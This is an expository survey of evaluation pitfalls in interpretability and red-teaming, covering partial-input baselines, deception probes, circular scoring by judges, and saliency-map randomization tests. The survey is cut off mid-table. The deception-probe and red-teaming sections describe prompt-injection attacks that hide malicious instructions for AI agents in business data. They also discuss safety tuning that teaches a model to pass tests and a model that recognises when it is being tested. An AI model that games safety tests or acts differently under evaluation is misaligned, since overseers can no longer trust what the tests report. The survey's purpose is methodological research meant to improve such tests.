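A partial-input baseline measures how well a model scores without the information that a test is supposed to require. Jakkli and colleagues ran one on multiple-choice questions about why a model had changed course in its reasoning. An activation oracle got 66% of 15 questions right. A language model that received only the words at the turning point, such as ". Wait", got 47%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the baseline scored 22 points above chance and the oracle scored 41. The 19-point difference is about three questions.

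Similar baselines weaken some evidence for introspection, a model's ability to report on its own internal states. In one experiment, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had models read false statements, such as that the capital of France is Rome. They used the models' activations to label how strongly each of the two competing beliefs was represented, then asked the models to predict the labels from examples. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) trained a simple classifier on just the two names, "France" and "Rome", as they enter the network.

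| Label to predict (three classes) | Model's own prediction | Classifier with two names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true belief | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B, false belief | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B, true belief | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B, false belief | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The table shows that a classifier with no access to the model's internal states can earn these scores. The classifier had more examples to learn from than the models did, so it might not be the better predictor under equal conditions.

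Deception probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of lying in a model's activations, need the same kind of baseline. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on pairs of prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be honest and the other to pretend to be deceptive, each followed by the same factual statement. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the text ended at, for example, "The blue whale is the..." and the probe could not learn whether the statement was true. But a search for the word "deceptive" in the prompts would sort these training examples perfectly. High accuracy on the training pairs would therefore not show that a probe detects deception. Accuracy in new situations is more useful evidence.

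On ten other datasets, the standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.69. Choosing the best prompt for each dataset after seeing the results raised this to 0.80. Probes trained and tested on different parts of the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Those probes could be detecting the model's intent to deceive or differences in wording between the honest and deceptive replies. Training a text-only classifier on the same split would help show which.

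In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) built nine tasks that involve analysing a model's written reasoning. They found that both probes and classifiers based on word frequencies often beat language models that read the reasoning, even on data unlike the training set. Testing on unlike data matters because results on data similar to the training set often reflect shortcuts specific to the dataset, as *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* (2026) warns.

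### When information about the input is the point

Defenders of verbalizers could object that a good explanation *should* convey information about the input. A network computes its activations from the input, and an auditor may want to know which parts of the input those activations retain. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) makes text recovery an explicit step. One model reconstructs text from an activation without seeing any question, and a separate model answers questions from that text alone.

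The objection is sound, and Li and colleagues accept that their benchmark can show whether a network has discarded information about its input. Requiring explanations to contain information that couldn't, even in principle, be worked out from the text would also be unreasonable. Once a network's weights are fixed, the text determines its activations, so a reader with the text, the weights and unlimited computing power could learn nothing new from any explanation. An explanation can only inform a reader who lacks at least one of these, which is why Qwen3-8B benefited from NLA explanations on a task that Opus 4.8 could do better from the text.

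The right control therefore depends on the claim.

| Claim | Control |
|---|---|
| The activation retains a fact from the text | Same question, with an activation from a different text |
| The answer comes from the target, not the verbalizer | Same verbalizer with no activation, or with a target that lacks the knowledge |
| The explanation reflects the target's state, not just the words | Same text, with a target whose training or activations differ |
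| The explanation helps a particular reader | Same reader, with the text alone |

For claims about the input, the alternatives also need to be similar enough to test the details. Denamganaï used an NLA's reconstructor to check whether the correct explanation of an activation fitted it better than a wrong one. The correct explanation won all 320 comparisons against explanations from different conversations, but only 60.2% of comparisons against copies of itself with a single false claim (standard error 6.7 points, chance 50%). Knowing the general topic of the conversation is enough to pass the first test but not the second. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observed the same weakness in Anthropic's NLAs, which were correct more often about the theme of a text than about specific details.

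## Circular scoring and the role of the judge

A score is circular when a result is graded with the same data, labels or judge that helped to choose or produce it. If the data are noisy or the judge makes mistakes, results that benefit from those errors are more likely to be chosen, and the same errors then raise their scores.

### Brain scans and pure noise

Neuroscientists studied this problem early because a brain scan contains far more measurements than anyone can report. The scan divides the brain into tens of thousands of small blocks, called voxels, and researchers often pick a few to analyse closely. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) uses the term "double dipping" for picking the voxels and analysing them with the same data.

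They demonstrated it with an experiment in which people looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers kept the voxels whose activity differed between any two conditions. They then learned the typical activity pattern for each condition from half of the scans and tried to identify the conditions in the other half. Accuracy was above 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. When they replaced the scans with random numbers, accuracy was just as high.

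Splitting the scans in half did not help because the researchers had already used all of them to pick the voxels. They had kept voxels whose noise happened to match across the two halves. Accuracy fell when they picked the voxels without using the test half.

| What the analysis tried to identify | Voxels picked with all the data | Voxels picked without the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Type of object, real scans | Above 90% | About 75% |
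| Task, real scans | Above 90% | Chance |
| Either one, random numbers | Above 90% | Chance |

The circular score was about the same for a real effect and for noise. But one of the two findings from the real scans remained after the correction, so a circular score doesn't prove that there is no real effect.

Reusing data can even guarantee a perfect score. With 100 voxels and 100 scans, a linear classifier can perfectly separate two conditions in the scans it learned from, whatever those scans contain. Kriegeskorte and colleagues knew of no neuroscience paper that had made this obvious mistake, but they found at least one circular analysis in 57 of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They did not conclude that the main claims of those papers were wrong, because the distortion may have been small or affected only a side result.

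*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) is a better-known warning from the same field, about a different error. The researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed a common test for brain activity. The test wrongly passes about one inactive voxel in 1,000, so about eight false alarms were likely, and none of the 16 survived a correction for the number of tests. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues distinguish this error, which came from running thousands of tests, from circularity. The analysis would have become circular if someone had then used the same scan to measure how strongly the 16 voxels responded. They would have looked very active because the researchers had selected them for appearing active in that scan.

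Testing on new data can reveal that a pattern was only noise, but it can't reveal every kind of circular reasoning. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) describes studies that inadvertently present existing knowledge as a new discovery, and estimates that the problem has affected more than 3,000 studies in a decade. A known fact will also show up in new data, so Rubinov recommends testing proposed discoveries against models that already include what is known.

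### Descriptions scored on the text they came from

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that many interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks. Circular scoring can make such explanations look even better. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) measured how much circular scoring matters for descriptions of single weights, the numbers a network learns in training. They compared two sparse language models, in which training forces nearly all weights to zero, with two ordinary (dense) ones.

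Setting a weight to zero changes the model's predictions at some positions in a text, and those positions show when the weight matters. A separate language model received the most affected positions and wrote 100 candidate descriptions, each a short program. One program, for example, checked whether the current word was "import" or "from". To score a description, the researchers removed the weight and then restored it only where the description applied. The share of the damage that this undid is the *recovery*. They also restored the weight only where the description did *not* apply, and called the share undone the *inverse*. The score is

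score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

and a description passes at 0.75.

A description that applies everywhere has a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0, so it gets a perfect score for every weight. To prevent this, the researchers rejected any description that applied to more than half of the text. They also worked out that a description that applies to a share *p* of positions chosen at random has a recovery of about *p* and an inverse of about 1 − *p*. Its score is therefore about *p*, which is at most 0.5 under the limit.

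The researchers picked the best of the 100 candidates using the text that had inspired them, then scored the winner again on new text.

| Model | Weights that pass on the original text | On new text | On ten new texts, stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on computer code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
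| Dense, trained on general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse code model lost about a twentieth of its passes on new text, while Pythia lost more than half. The circular score therefore inflated the least interpretable model's results the most. The code model's pass rate was three times Pythia's on the original text and seven times on new text.

The limit of 0.5 for random descriptions is an average, and the best of 100 can score much higher. Suppose that removing a weight does equal damage at ten positions and none elsewhere. A description that applies to a random half of the text has a 5.5% chance of covering at least eight of the ten, which is enough to pass. The best of 100 such descriptions has a 99.6% chance of passing. On a new text with ten affected positions, that description again has a 5.5% chance of passing.

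Averaging over ten new texts removes most of the remaining luck, which partly explains why the last column is so much lower. But that column also uses a stricter rule, which requires the average to exceed 0.75 and be reliably higher than a baseline for uninterpretable weights. The code model's fall from 35.3% to 15.0% therefore does not measure circularity.

All the new texts came from the same source as the original, so the descriptions might still fail on other kinds of text. The pass rates also varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

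### When a judge guides the search

In red-teaming, the same judge often guides an attack and decides whether it succeeded. Many automated attacks run in a loop in which a program tries variations of a request, a judge scores the replies, and the program keeps or revises the most promising attempts. If that judge also decides the final result, a reply can count as a success either because it is harmful or because the judge mistakes it for harmful.

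Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how a judge's errors affect an attack success rate:

expected measured rate = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

Here *α* is the true success rate. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes the judge accepts, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures it accepts. If no attack really succeeds, *α* is 0 and the measured rate equals FPR. If the judge accepts successes and failures equally often, TPR equals FPR and the measured rate is the same for every system.

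A search guided by the judge makes this worse because it raises the false positive rate. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of failed replies, and the search runs against a model that never gives a harmful reply. If the search submits only replies the judge has accepted, the judge's false positive rate on the submitted replies is 100%. A second judge with the same 5% error rate would accept 5% of them if its mistakes were unrelated to the first judge's, and all of them if it made the same mistakes.

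For their attack method, Huang and colleagues drew 392 replies to each request, then used one model to pick the best reply and another to judge it. Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with the judge doing both jobs, and the success rate was only modestly higher. Either circularity added little in this case, or the two models shared many mistakes. The second explanation is plausible because Huang and colleagues trained both models in the same way, on different samples of the same kind of data.

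Even without a guided search, a judge's errors can make equally safe systems appear to differ in safety. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly, yet the measured success rates are 0.46 and 0.60. The error rates in this table are calculated from those figures.

| System | True success rate | TPR | FPR | Measured rate |
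|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

*α* = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For both system A and system B, this is 0.30 / 0.60. The correction needs separate error rates for each system, which few studies report. It can matter in practice, because some judges often mistook a safe behaviour peculiar to Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. Error rates can also differ between attack methods, because those that add meaningless text to a request may draw more confused replies, which common judges sometimes count as successes.

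### Eight judges, the same replies

Choosing a judge also means choosing a definition of harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition, while 23 gave none. Most of the others adopted a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge.

The researchers then applied eight judges from these papers to the same 1,040 replies, which one attack method had drawn from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. One of the researchers also labelled every reply by hand. The judges unanimously rejected 918 replies and unanimously accepted ten. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that the researcher had labelled as successes.

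| Judge | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |

HarmBench's classifier made Llama 3 look safer, though the difference could be due to chance given the number of comparisons. It failed to flag 14 of Llama 3's replies to requests for misinformation. OpenAI's tool made Llama 3 look more vulnerable, and that difference is probably not due to chance. The tool scored replies without the requests, and it flagged 32 that appear to have been refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

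Real successes were rare, so false positives had a large effect on the rates. OpenAI's tool accepted 58 replies, 45 of which the human had rejected. Its overall rate of 5.6% is close to the human's 4.6%, but the two mostly accepted different replies.

Simple agreement with a human can hide this problem. OpenAI's tool agreed with the human on 92.3% of the replies, but a null judge that rejected everything would have agreed on 95.4%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

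kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The null judge gets 0 and OpenAI's tool gets 0.21. The best of the eight judges, a language model with written criteria for harm, gets 0.81.

The human labels are only one standard, since the person who wrote the guideline also assigned all the labels. Wan and colleagues recommend stating the criterion, checking the judge against a small labelled sample and reporting results from more than one judge. The choice of judge matters less when the differences are large. All eight judges rated a second attack method as far more successful than the first, although their estimates of the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points.

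### A judge inside the system

The clearest measurement of circular judging comes from research on search engines. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) studied UMBRELA, a tool that uses a language model to grade how relevant a document is to a query. The paper took 60 systems from a 2024 competition, sorted each system's results by UMBRELA's grades, and evaluated the new rankings with both UMBRELA and human assessors.

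| | Original systems | Systems sorted by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of systems that UMBRELA and humans ranked in opposite order | 8% | 18% |
| Correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's tau) | 0.84 | 0.63 |

After the sorting, twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 under UMBRELA's grades, but only 0.68 to 0.72 under the human assessors' grades. The high scores largely follow from the procedure, because sorting documents by a judge's grades produces the ideal order under those grades. A system can then lose points only for relevant documents that it never found. Among the top 20 systems, where a researcher most needs to know which is best, the correlation fell to 0.44.

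The human scores also rose after the sorting, so UMBRELA was a useful component. A judge that guides a red team's search could be useful too, because its feedback may really produce stronger attacks. Dietz and colleagues object only to grading the result with the judge that helped produce it. They suggest reserving one language model for evaluation, or having several vote and excluding any related to the system under test. Human graders can also help, but people who see a model's verdict first tend to agree with it, even when it is wrong. An evaluator can test for this by inserting wrong verdicts and checking whether the graders notice.

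### Scoring the results again with a second judge

Circular judging does not always inflate a score. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tested whether AI agents follow malicious instructions hidden in emails, documents and other business data. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the attacks and judged them, and its verdicts on failed attempts guided the next ones. Such a loop could reward an attack for exploiting the judge's mistakes.

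To check, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rescore the records of 178 attempts, rating each as a success, a partial success or a failure. The two judges agreed with a kappa of 0.830. The table below counts partial successes as successes.

| | GPT-5.4: success | GPT-5.4: failure |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku: success | 89 | 3 |
| Haiku: failure | 11 | 75 |

The judges agreed on 92.1% of the attempts, almost the same share as OpenAI's moderation tool and the human in the study by Wan and colleagues. But kappa is 0.842 here, compared with 0.21 in that study, because about half of the attempts succeeded, so a judge that always gave the same verdict would have been right only about half the time. GPT-5.4 confirmed 89 of the 92 successes that Haiku had counted and added 11 more. If Haiku had been lenient towards its own attacks, GPT-5.4 would have found fewer successes than Haiku.

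The judges probably agree partly because the benchmark's criteria are precise. For example, a judge might have to check whether the agent sent an email to a particular address, which leaves less room for interpretation than deciding whether a reply is harmful. However, Haiku was also the target in all 178 attempts, so the judges might agree less about other models. No human labelled the attempts, so the two judges could also be making the same mistakes.

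Rescoring also can't correct for how the researchers chose the scenarios. They kept only those in which an attack on Haiku had at least partly succeeded during development. Dingeto and Leeney acknowledge that this inflates the success rates, and they put more weight on how the models rank. But the selection probably raises Haiku's rate more than the others', which makes its place in the ranking doubtful. Attacks succeeded in 79.5% of scenarios against Haiku and 32.1% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Testing both models on scenarios chosen without using either would show how much of that gap remains.

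### Adjusting a model until it passes

Selection can also weaken the evidence for releasing a model. A developer might run a set of safety tests, adjust the model after any failures, and repeat until it passes. If the developer releases only versions that pass, every released model will have passed whether or not it is safe, so someone who knows this rule learns nothing more from the passing results.

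The model's release may still be evidence that it is safe. Suppose that one version in ten is safe, that safe versions always pass, and that unsafe ones pass 5% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 20. If the adjustments are unrelated to the tests, the first version to pass has a 69% chance of being safe, however many versions the developer tries, so repeating the tests does not by itself make them useless. But if none of the versions is safe, the developer will still release one, after 20 attempts on average.

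The evidence weakens further if the adjustments teach the model to pass the tests without making it safe in general. If unsafe versions then pass 80% of the time, the probability that the released model is safe falls to 12%, barely above the initial 10%.

An adjustment can also seem to work when it has done nothing. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example in which researchers group neurons by their activity before an experiment, and the least active ones then become more active. Chance alone can produce this pattern, because some of those neurons were only temporarily quiet. Similarly, a model with a 10% chance of failing any prompt will fail about 100 out of 1,000. If the developer adjusts the model and reruns only those 100 prompts, the model will pass about 90 of them even if the adjustment had no effect.

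Developers can reply that they keep some tests out of this loop. A test that never guided training should still catch most unsafe versions. If only 5% of unsafe versions pass it, and its errors are unrelated to those of the other tests, a pass would raise the probability of safety in the example from 12% to 74%.

A reserved test keeps its full value only while its results do not influence the model. Once a developer adjusts a model that failed the test and tries again, the results are influencing the model. Developers can slow this down by running the test rarely and telling the training team only whether the model passed. The test also needs a different design from the others, since a model that has learned to handle one style of prompt may pass new prompts in the same style. Even then, the test may not catch a model that recognises when it is being tested.

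A developer may also have testers invent new attacks for each version, so that the adjustments cannot target a fixed list. This makes passing harder, but if the developer stops when the testers run out of successful attacks, the released model is still one that those testers could not break. Testing by a different team would provide more independent evidence. Developers could also publish the results for every version, with separate scores for the reserved tests. Outsiders could then see how many versions failed and whether scores improved only on the tests that guided the adjustments.

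## Randomization tests for explanations of model decisions

Fresh data and a second judge can expose a circular score, but they may not reveal that an explanation is unrelated to the model. This is a risk with *saliency maps*, which are meant to mark the pixels of an image or the words of a text that mattered most to a model's decision. A hospital might use one to check whether a network that finds tumours relies on the tumour or on a label in the corner of the scan. There is usually no correct map to compare it with, so people often judge it by whether it looks sensible.

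An edge detector is a simple program that marks where an image's brightness changes sharply. Given a photo of a bird, it outlines the bird, and the outline could pass for an explanation of why a network answered "bird". But the program never uses the network, so the outline would be the same for a network that had learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared an edge detector's output with the maps from several popular explanation methods and found some of them strikingly similar. They proposed two tests that a method should fail if, like an edge detector, it ignores the network.

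### Randomizing the weights or the labels

The weight randomization test checks whether a map depends on what the network has learned:

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers, compute the map again and measure how similar the two maps are.
3. Repeat this one layer further back each time, until no learned weights remain.

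In a variant, the researcher randomizes only one layer to see how much the map depends on it.

In the label randomization test, the researcher shuffles the labels among the training images and trains a second network of the same design until it has memorised the shuffled labels (Adebayo and colleagues required over 95% accuracy on the training images). This network can only guess the labels of new images. If its maps look like those of the properly trained network, the maps cannot be explaining the relationship between images and labels, because the second network could not learn that relationship.

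Both tests need a measure of similarity. Adebayo and colleagues used Spearman rank correlation, with and without the signs of the values, to compare how two maps rank the pixels. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images, and HOG similarity, which measures whether edges run in the same directions. All of these measures were within 0.002 of zero between a gradient map and random noise.

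### An example with two weights

Take the function *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, with the input *x* = (8, 1). Suppose training produced the weights (1, 4) and randomization replaced them with (−3, 2). The table compares three ways of explaining the output.

| Explanation | Trained weights | Random weights | Larger value, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient: (*w*₁, *w*₂) | (1, 4) | (−3, 2) | Second, then first |
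| Gradient times input: (*w*₁*x*₁, *w*₂*x*₂) | (8, 4) | (−24, 2) | First both times |
| Input only: (*x*₁, *x*₂) | (8, 1) | (8, 1) | First both times |

The gradient, which measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, passes the test, and the input-only method fails. The result for gradient times input depends on how the explanations are compared. Its values change and one changes sign, but a picture showing only their sizes would still highlight the first input.

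Other random weights would usually put the two inputs in the same order. If both weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero, the first input gets the larger absolute value in about 92% of draws, because *w*₂ would have to be more than eight times the size of *w*₁ to reverse the order. In an image with a black background, where the pixel values are zero, every background pixel gets a value of zero whatever the weights are, so the outline of the object stays visible.

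Integrated gradients, a widely used method, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline (often a black image) to the input, then multiplies by the difference between the two. For this function and a baseline of zero, it gives the same result as gradient times input. (Adebayo and colleagues' formula for the linear case gives half that, but the gradient of a linear function is constant, so the extra factor is a slip.)

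### Which methods failed

Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test in 17 stages on Inception v3, an image classifier, and also ran it on smaller networks that recognise digits and clothing. The plain gradient passed, as did GradCAM, which combines the activations of a late layer according to their influence on the answer. Guided backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which produces clean, attractive maps. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM map by the guided backpropagation map, also failed.

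In one demonstration, they applied guided backpropagation to a network that estimates children's ages from X-rays of their bones. The map from the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the one they got after randomizing every weight.

The finding that the maps of both failing methods never change was too strong. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that a bug in the original code kept these maps identical when early layers changed. But Sixt and colleagues also randomized the last layer in their own experiments, and the guided backpropagation maps stayed the same.

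Integrated gradients and gradient times input behaved as in the two-weight example. The bird was still recognisable in their maps after several stages of randomization, although the signed rank correlation dropped to about zero almost immediately. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, confirmed the cause by removing the multiplication by the input. This cut the SSIM between the original and randomized maps by almost half, and the maps looked random from the third layer onwards.

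On text, integrated gradients passed with or without multiplication by the input, so a method that fails on photographs can still pass on text. A language model represents each word by many numbers, and the researchers added up those numbers' contributions to get one score per word. Positive and negative contributions probably cancelled out, leaving little of the input's own pattern in the scores.

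Even the plain gradient can resemble an edge detector's output when the network is very simple. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one small filter that slides over the image. The gradient at a pixel depends only on where the filter is active nearby. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges appear in the gradient map even if the filter is random.

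### Why some maps lose the later layers

Sixt and colleagues found a mathematical reason for many of the failures. A family of methods starts with the network's output and passes a quantity called relevance back, layer by layer, to the pixels. Each step multiplies a list of relevance values by a matrix. Several of these methods, including common forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), count only positive contributions, so their matrices contain no negative numbers.

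Suppose each layer has two units, and every layer divides relevance in the same way. The first unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit in the layer below and 30% to the second. The second unit passes 40% to the first unit below and 60% to the second. An explanation of the answer "cat" starts with all the relevance in the first unit, and an explanation of "dog" starts with all of it in the second.

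| Layers passed | Explaining "cat" | Explaining "dog" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) | 0.30 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |

After ten layers the gap is about 0.000006, and both explanations are approximately (0.571, 0.429). Each layer replaces the relevance values with a weighted average of the matrix's columns, so the result must lie between those columns, and each further layer narrows the range.

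Sixt and colleagues prove the general result. Under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which has the form *cγ*ᵀ, where *c* and *γ* are fixed vectors. Multiplying it by any vector *v* gives

(*cγ*ᵀ)*v* = *c*(*γ*ᵀ*v*)

Here *v* holds everything from the later layers, and *γ*ᵀ*v* is a single number. The later layers can therefore change only the overall scale or sign of the map, even though the last layer determines whether the model outputs "cat" or "dog". Researchers usually rescale maps before displaying them, which removes the difference in scale.

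The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues also measured the effect in real networks. They started with pairs of random relevance vectors at a late layer, passed them back through the network and compared the results. For most methods, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. On the classifier VGG-16, one form of LRP gave nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

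DeepLIFT was an exception. It also passes relevance back by special rules, but it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged as the theory predicted, which is good evidence that the interaction had prevented convergence. The theorem does not apply to guided backpropagation, because discarding negative values at each step makes the calculation nonlinear, so that method needs a separate explanation.

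*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends such maps as showing the input information a network uses, not a score for each input. These maps cannot explain why a network chose one class over another, but Sixt and colleagues themselves suggest that they may be enough for brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, where the disease affects the whole brain and little in the image points to a different answer.

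### Tasks where the right map should not change

In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the correct map for a trained network marks the digit. A random network's map may also mark the digit, because there is nothing else to mark. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similar maps provide little evidence about the method in such a case. Photographs with one large object in the centre may have the same problem.

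They built tasks in which a trained network has to disregard part of the picture:

- Some digits lose their bottom half, and the network has to report whether the digit is complete.
- Some pictures contain a digit and a rectangle or circle. One network identifies the digit and another identifies the shape.
- Each picture contains two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determines the label.

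Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. For the espresso and baboon, the trained network's map marked only the espresso, while the random network's map marked both. The plain gradient did the same, so Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason on this test to prefer it to guided backpropagation. They based this on example maps, not measured similarities.

This result is compatible with the failures that Sixt and colleagues found. Yona and Greenfeld compared networks that differed in both their early and late layers. Guided backpropagation may have passed because the early layers had learned to suppress the baboon, even if the map hardly depends on the last layer. Randomizing only the last layers of the espresso network would help test this explanation.

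### What random weights leave intact

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise a different objection, about the order of randomization. Starting from the last layer leaves the early layers working normally. If those layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, later layers cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomization.

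Strongly active units also tend to stay influential after the weights are randomized. If one group of units is at least ten times as active as another of the same size, and the weights are drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, the less active group makes the larger contribution in at most about 6% of draws. This is the same calculation as in the two-weight example, applied inside the network.

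Binder and colleagues give an even clearer case in ResNet-34, a network with skip connections that carry signals around some layers. When they randomized one late layer, the network's outputs remained strongly correlated with the original ones, and the maps barely changed. Completely different maps would have misrepresented the network, because its behaviour was largely the same.

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) reports the pattern expected from this argument. As the test randomized layers from the last one backward, the shape of a sea lion disappeared from the map before the fine edges did, because the layers that detect edges were still intact. Edges that are still visible halfway through the test are therefore weak evidence against a method.

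### Why noisy maps score well

Binder and colleagues' other objection is that the similarity measures favour noise. For two patches *A* and *B*, SSIM includes the factor

(2*σ*_AB + *C*) / (*σ*_A² + *σ*_B² + *C*)

where *σ*_AB is their covariance, *σ*_A² and *σ*_B² are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. If the variances are equal and much larger than *C*, this is approximately the correlation between the patches. Unrelated noise has a correlation of about zero, so it looks maximally sensitive to the weights.

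The test is therefore a degenerate metric for *ranking* explanation methods. A program that outputs fresh random noise for every network gets close to the best possible score. Plain gradients in deep networks are noisy too, which may partly explain why they scored so well.

Binder and colleagues also blurred the regions ranked highest in each map and measured how much the network's output fell. By this measure, guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP clearly beat the gradient methods, the reverse of their order in the randomization test.

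The blurring test produces unnatural images, and some removal tests leak the answer through the shape of the removed region. A map that outlines the only object in a photograph could also do well on the blurring test without depending on the last layer. So guided backpropagation may be good at finding pixels that matter to a network but poor at showing why the network chose a particular class.

### Repaired versions of the test

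Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two changes to the randomization test. Their smoothed version averages the maps from 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before making the comparison, which removes some of the noise in the maps. The gradient methods then looked less sensitive to randomization, as Binder and colleagues would expect. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes explains only a small part of the difference.

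The other version randomizes the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes:

score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

To calculate the entropy, the researchers sort the map's values into bins. Entropy is low when most values fall into a few bins and high when they are spread evenly. An edge detector scores zero because its map does not change, and fresh noise scores about zero because its entropy is about the same both times. This version therefore rejects both null systems, as an evaluator would want. Its weakness is that the bins don't record position, so the score would also be zero if a map's highest values moved from the cat to the dog without changing.

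Hedström and colleagues compared the reliability of the three versions by checking whether small disturbances left the results unchanged and large ones altered them. Across 16 combinations of data, network and explanation methods, the entropy version did best nine times, the smoothed version seven times and the original never. Many of the differences were within the margin of error, and all the average scores were between 0.52 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect. Random maps still ranked above some real methods in some settings.

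The ranking of methods also changed. Guided backpropagation moved above the plain gradient, and no method was best on every task. Every method's explanations changed at least slightly when the weights did, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that all the methods pass if the test only requires some sensitivity to the weights.

### What a failure or a pass proves

Failing the randomization test shows that a map does not depend on the randomized part of the network, provided that randomizing that part changed the network's behaviour and should have changed the correct map. The method is then unsuitable for finding faults in that part. The map may still mark the right pixels, as an edge detector does when the object is the only thing in the picture.

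Passing a randomization test shows much less than failing one, because the map may depend on the weights in an irrelevant way or may just be noisy. Passing one randomization test also does not guarantee passing another. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that randomizing the weights changed maps moderately to strongly, but that most gradient-based maps changed only slightly when the researchers shuffled the image's pixels.

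Different methods can pass a randomization test and still contradict one another. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a study that compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. They attribute much of this disagreement to different assumptions, such as which baseline to compare an input with. Randomizing the weights cannot show which assumption suits a given question.

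Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to detect whether randomization has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. They also object that a randomized network is unlike anything a developer would deploy. Sixt and colleagues compared maps for different classes, which avoids that problem because it leaves the trained network unchanged. The maps for the correct class and a random class had an SSIM very close to 1 for the converging methods, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest.

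### How researchers use the tests now

Researchers continued to run the weight test on new explanation methods in 2025 and 2026, usually alongside other evaluations. Some still judge the result by eye. For example, *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) supports its method by noting that the maps "change visibly" as the weights become random. A visible change is enough to rule out a method that only detects edges, but not one that outputs noise.

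Measured results can also conflict. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of VGG-16 and compared maps with three measures. Lower values mean the map changed more.

| Method | HOG similarity | Signed rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
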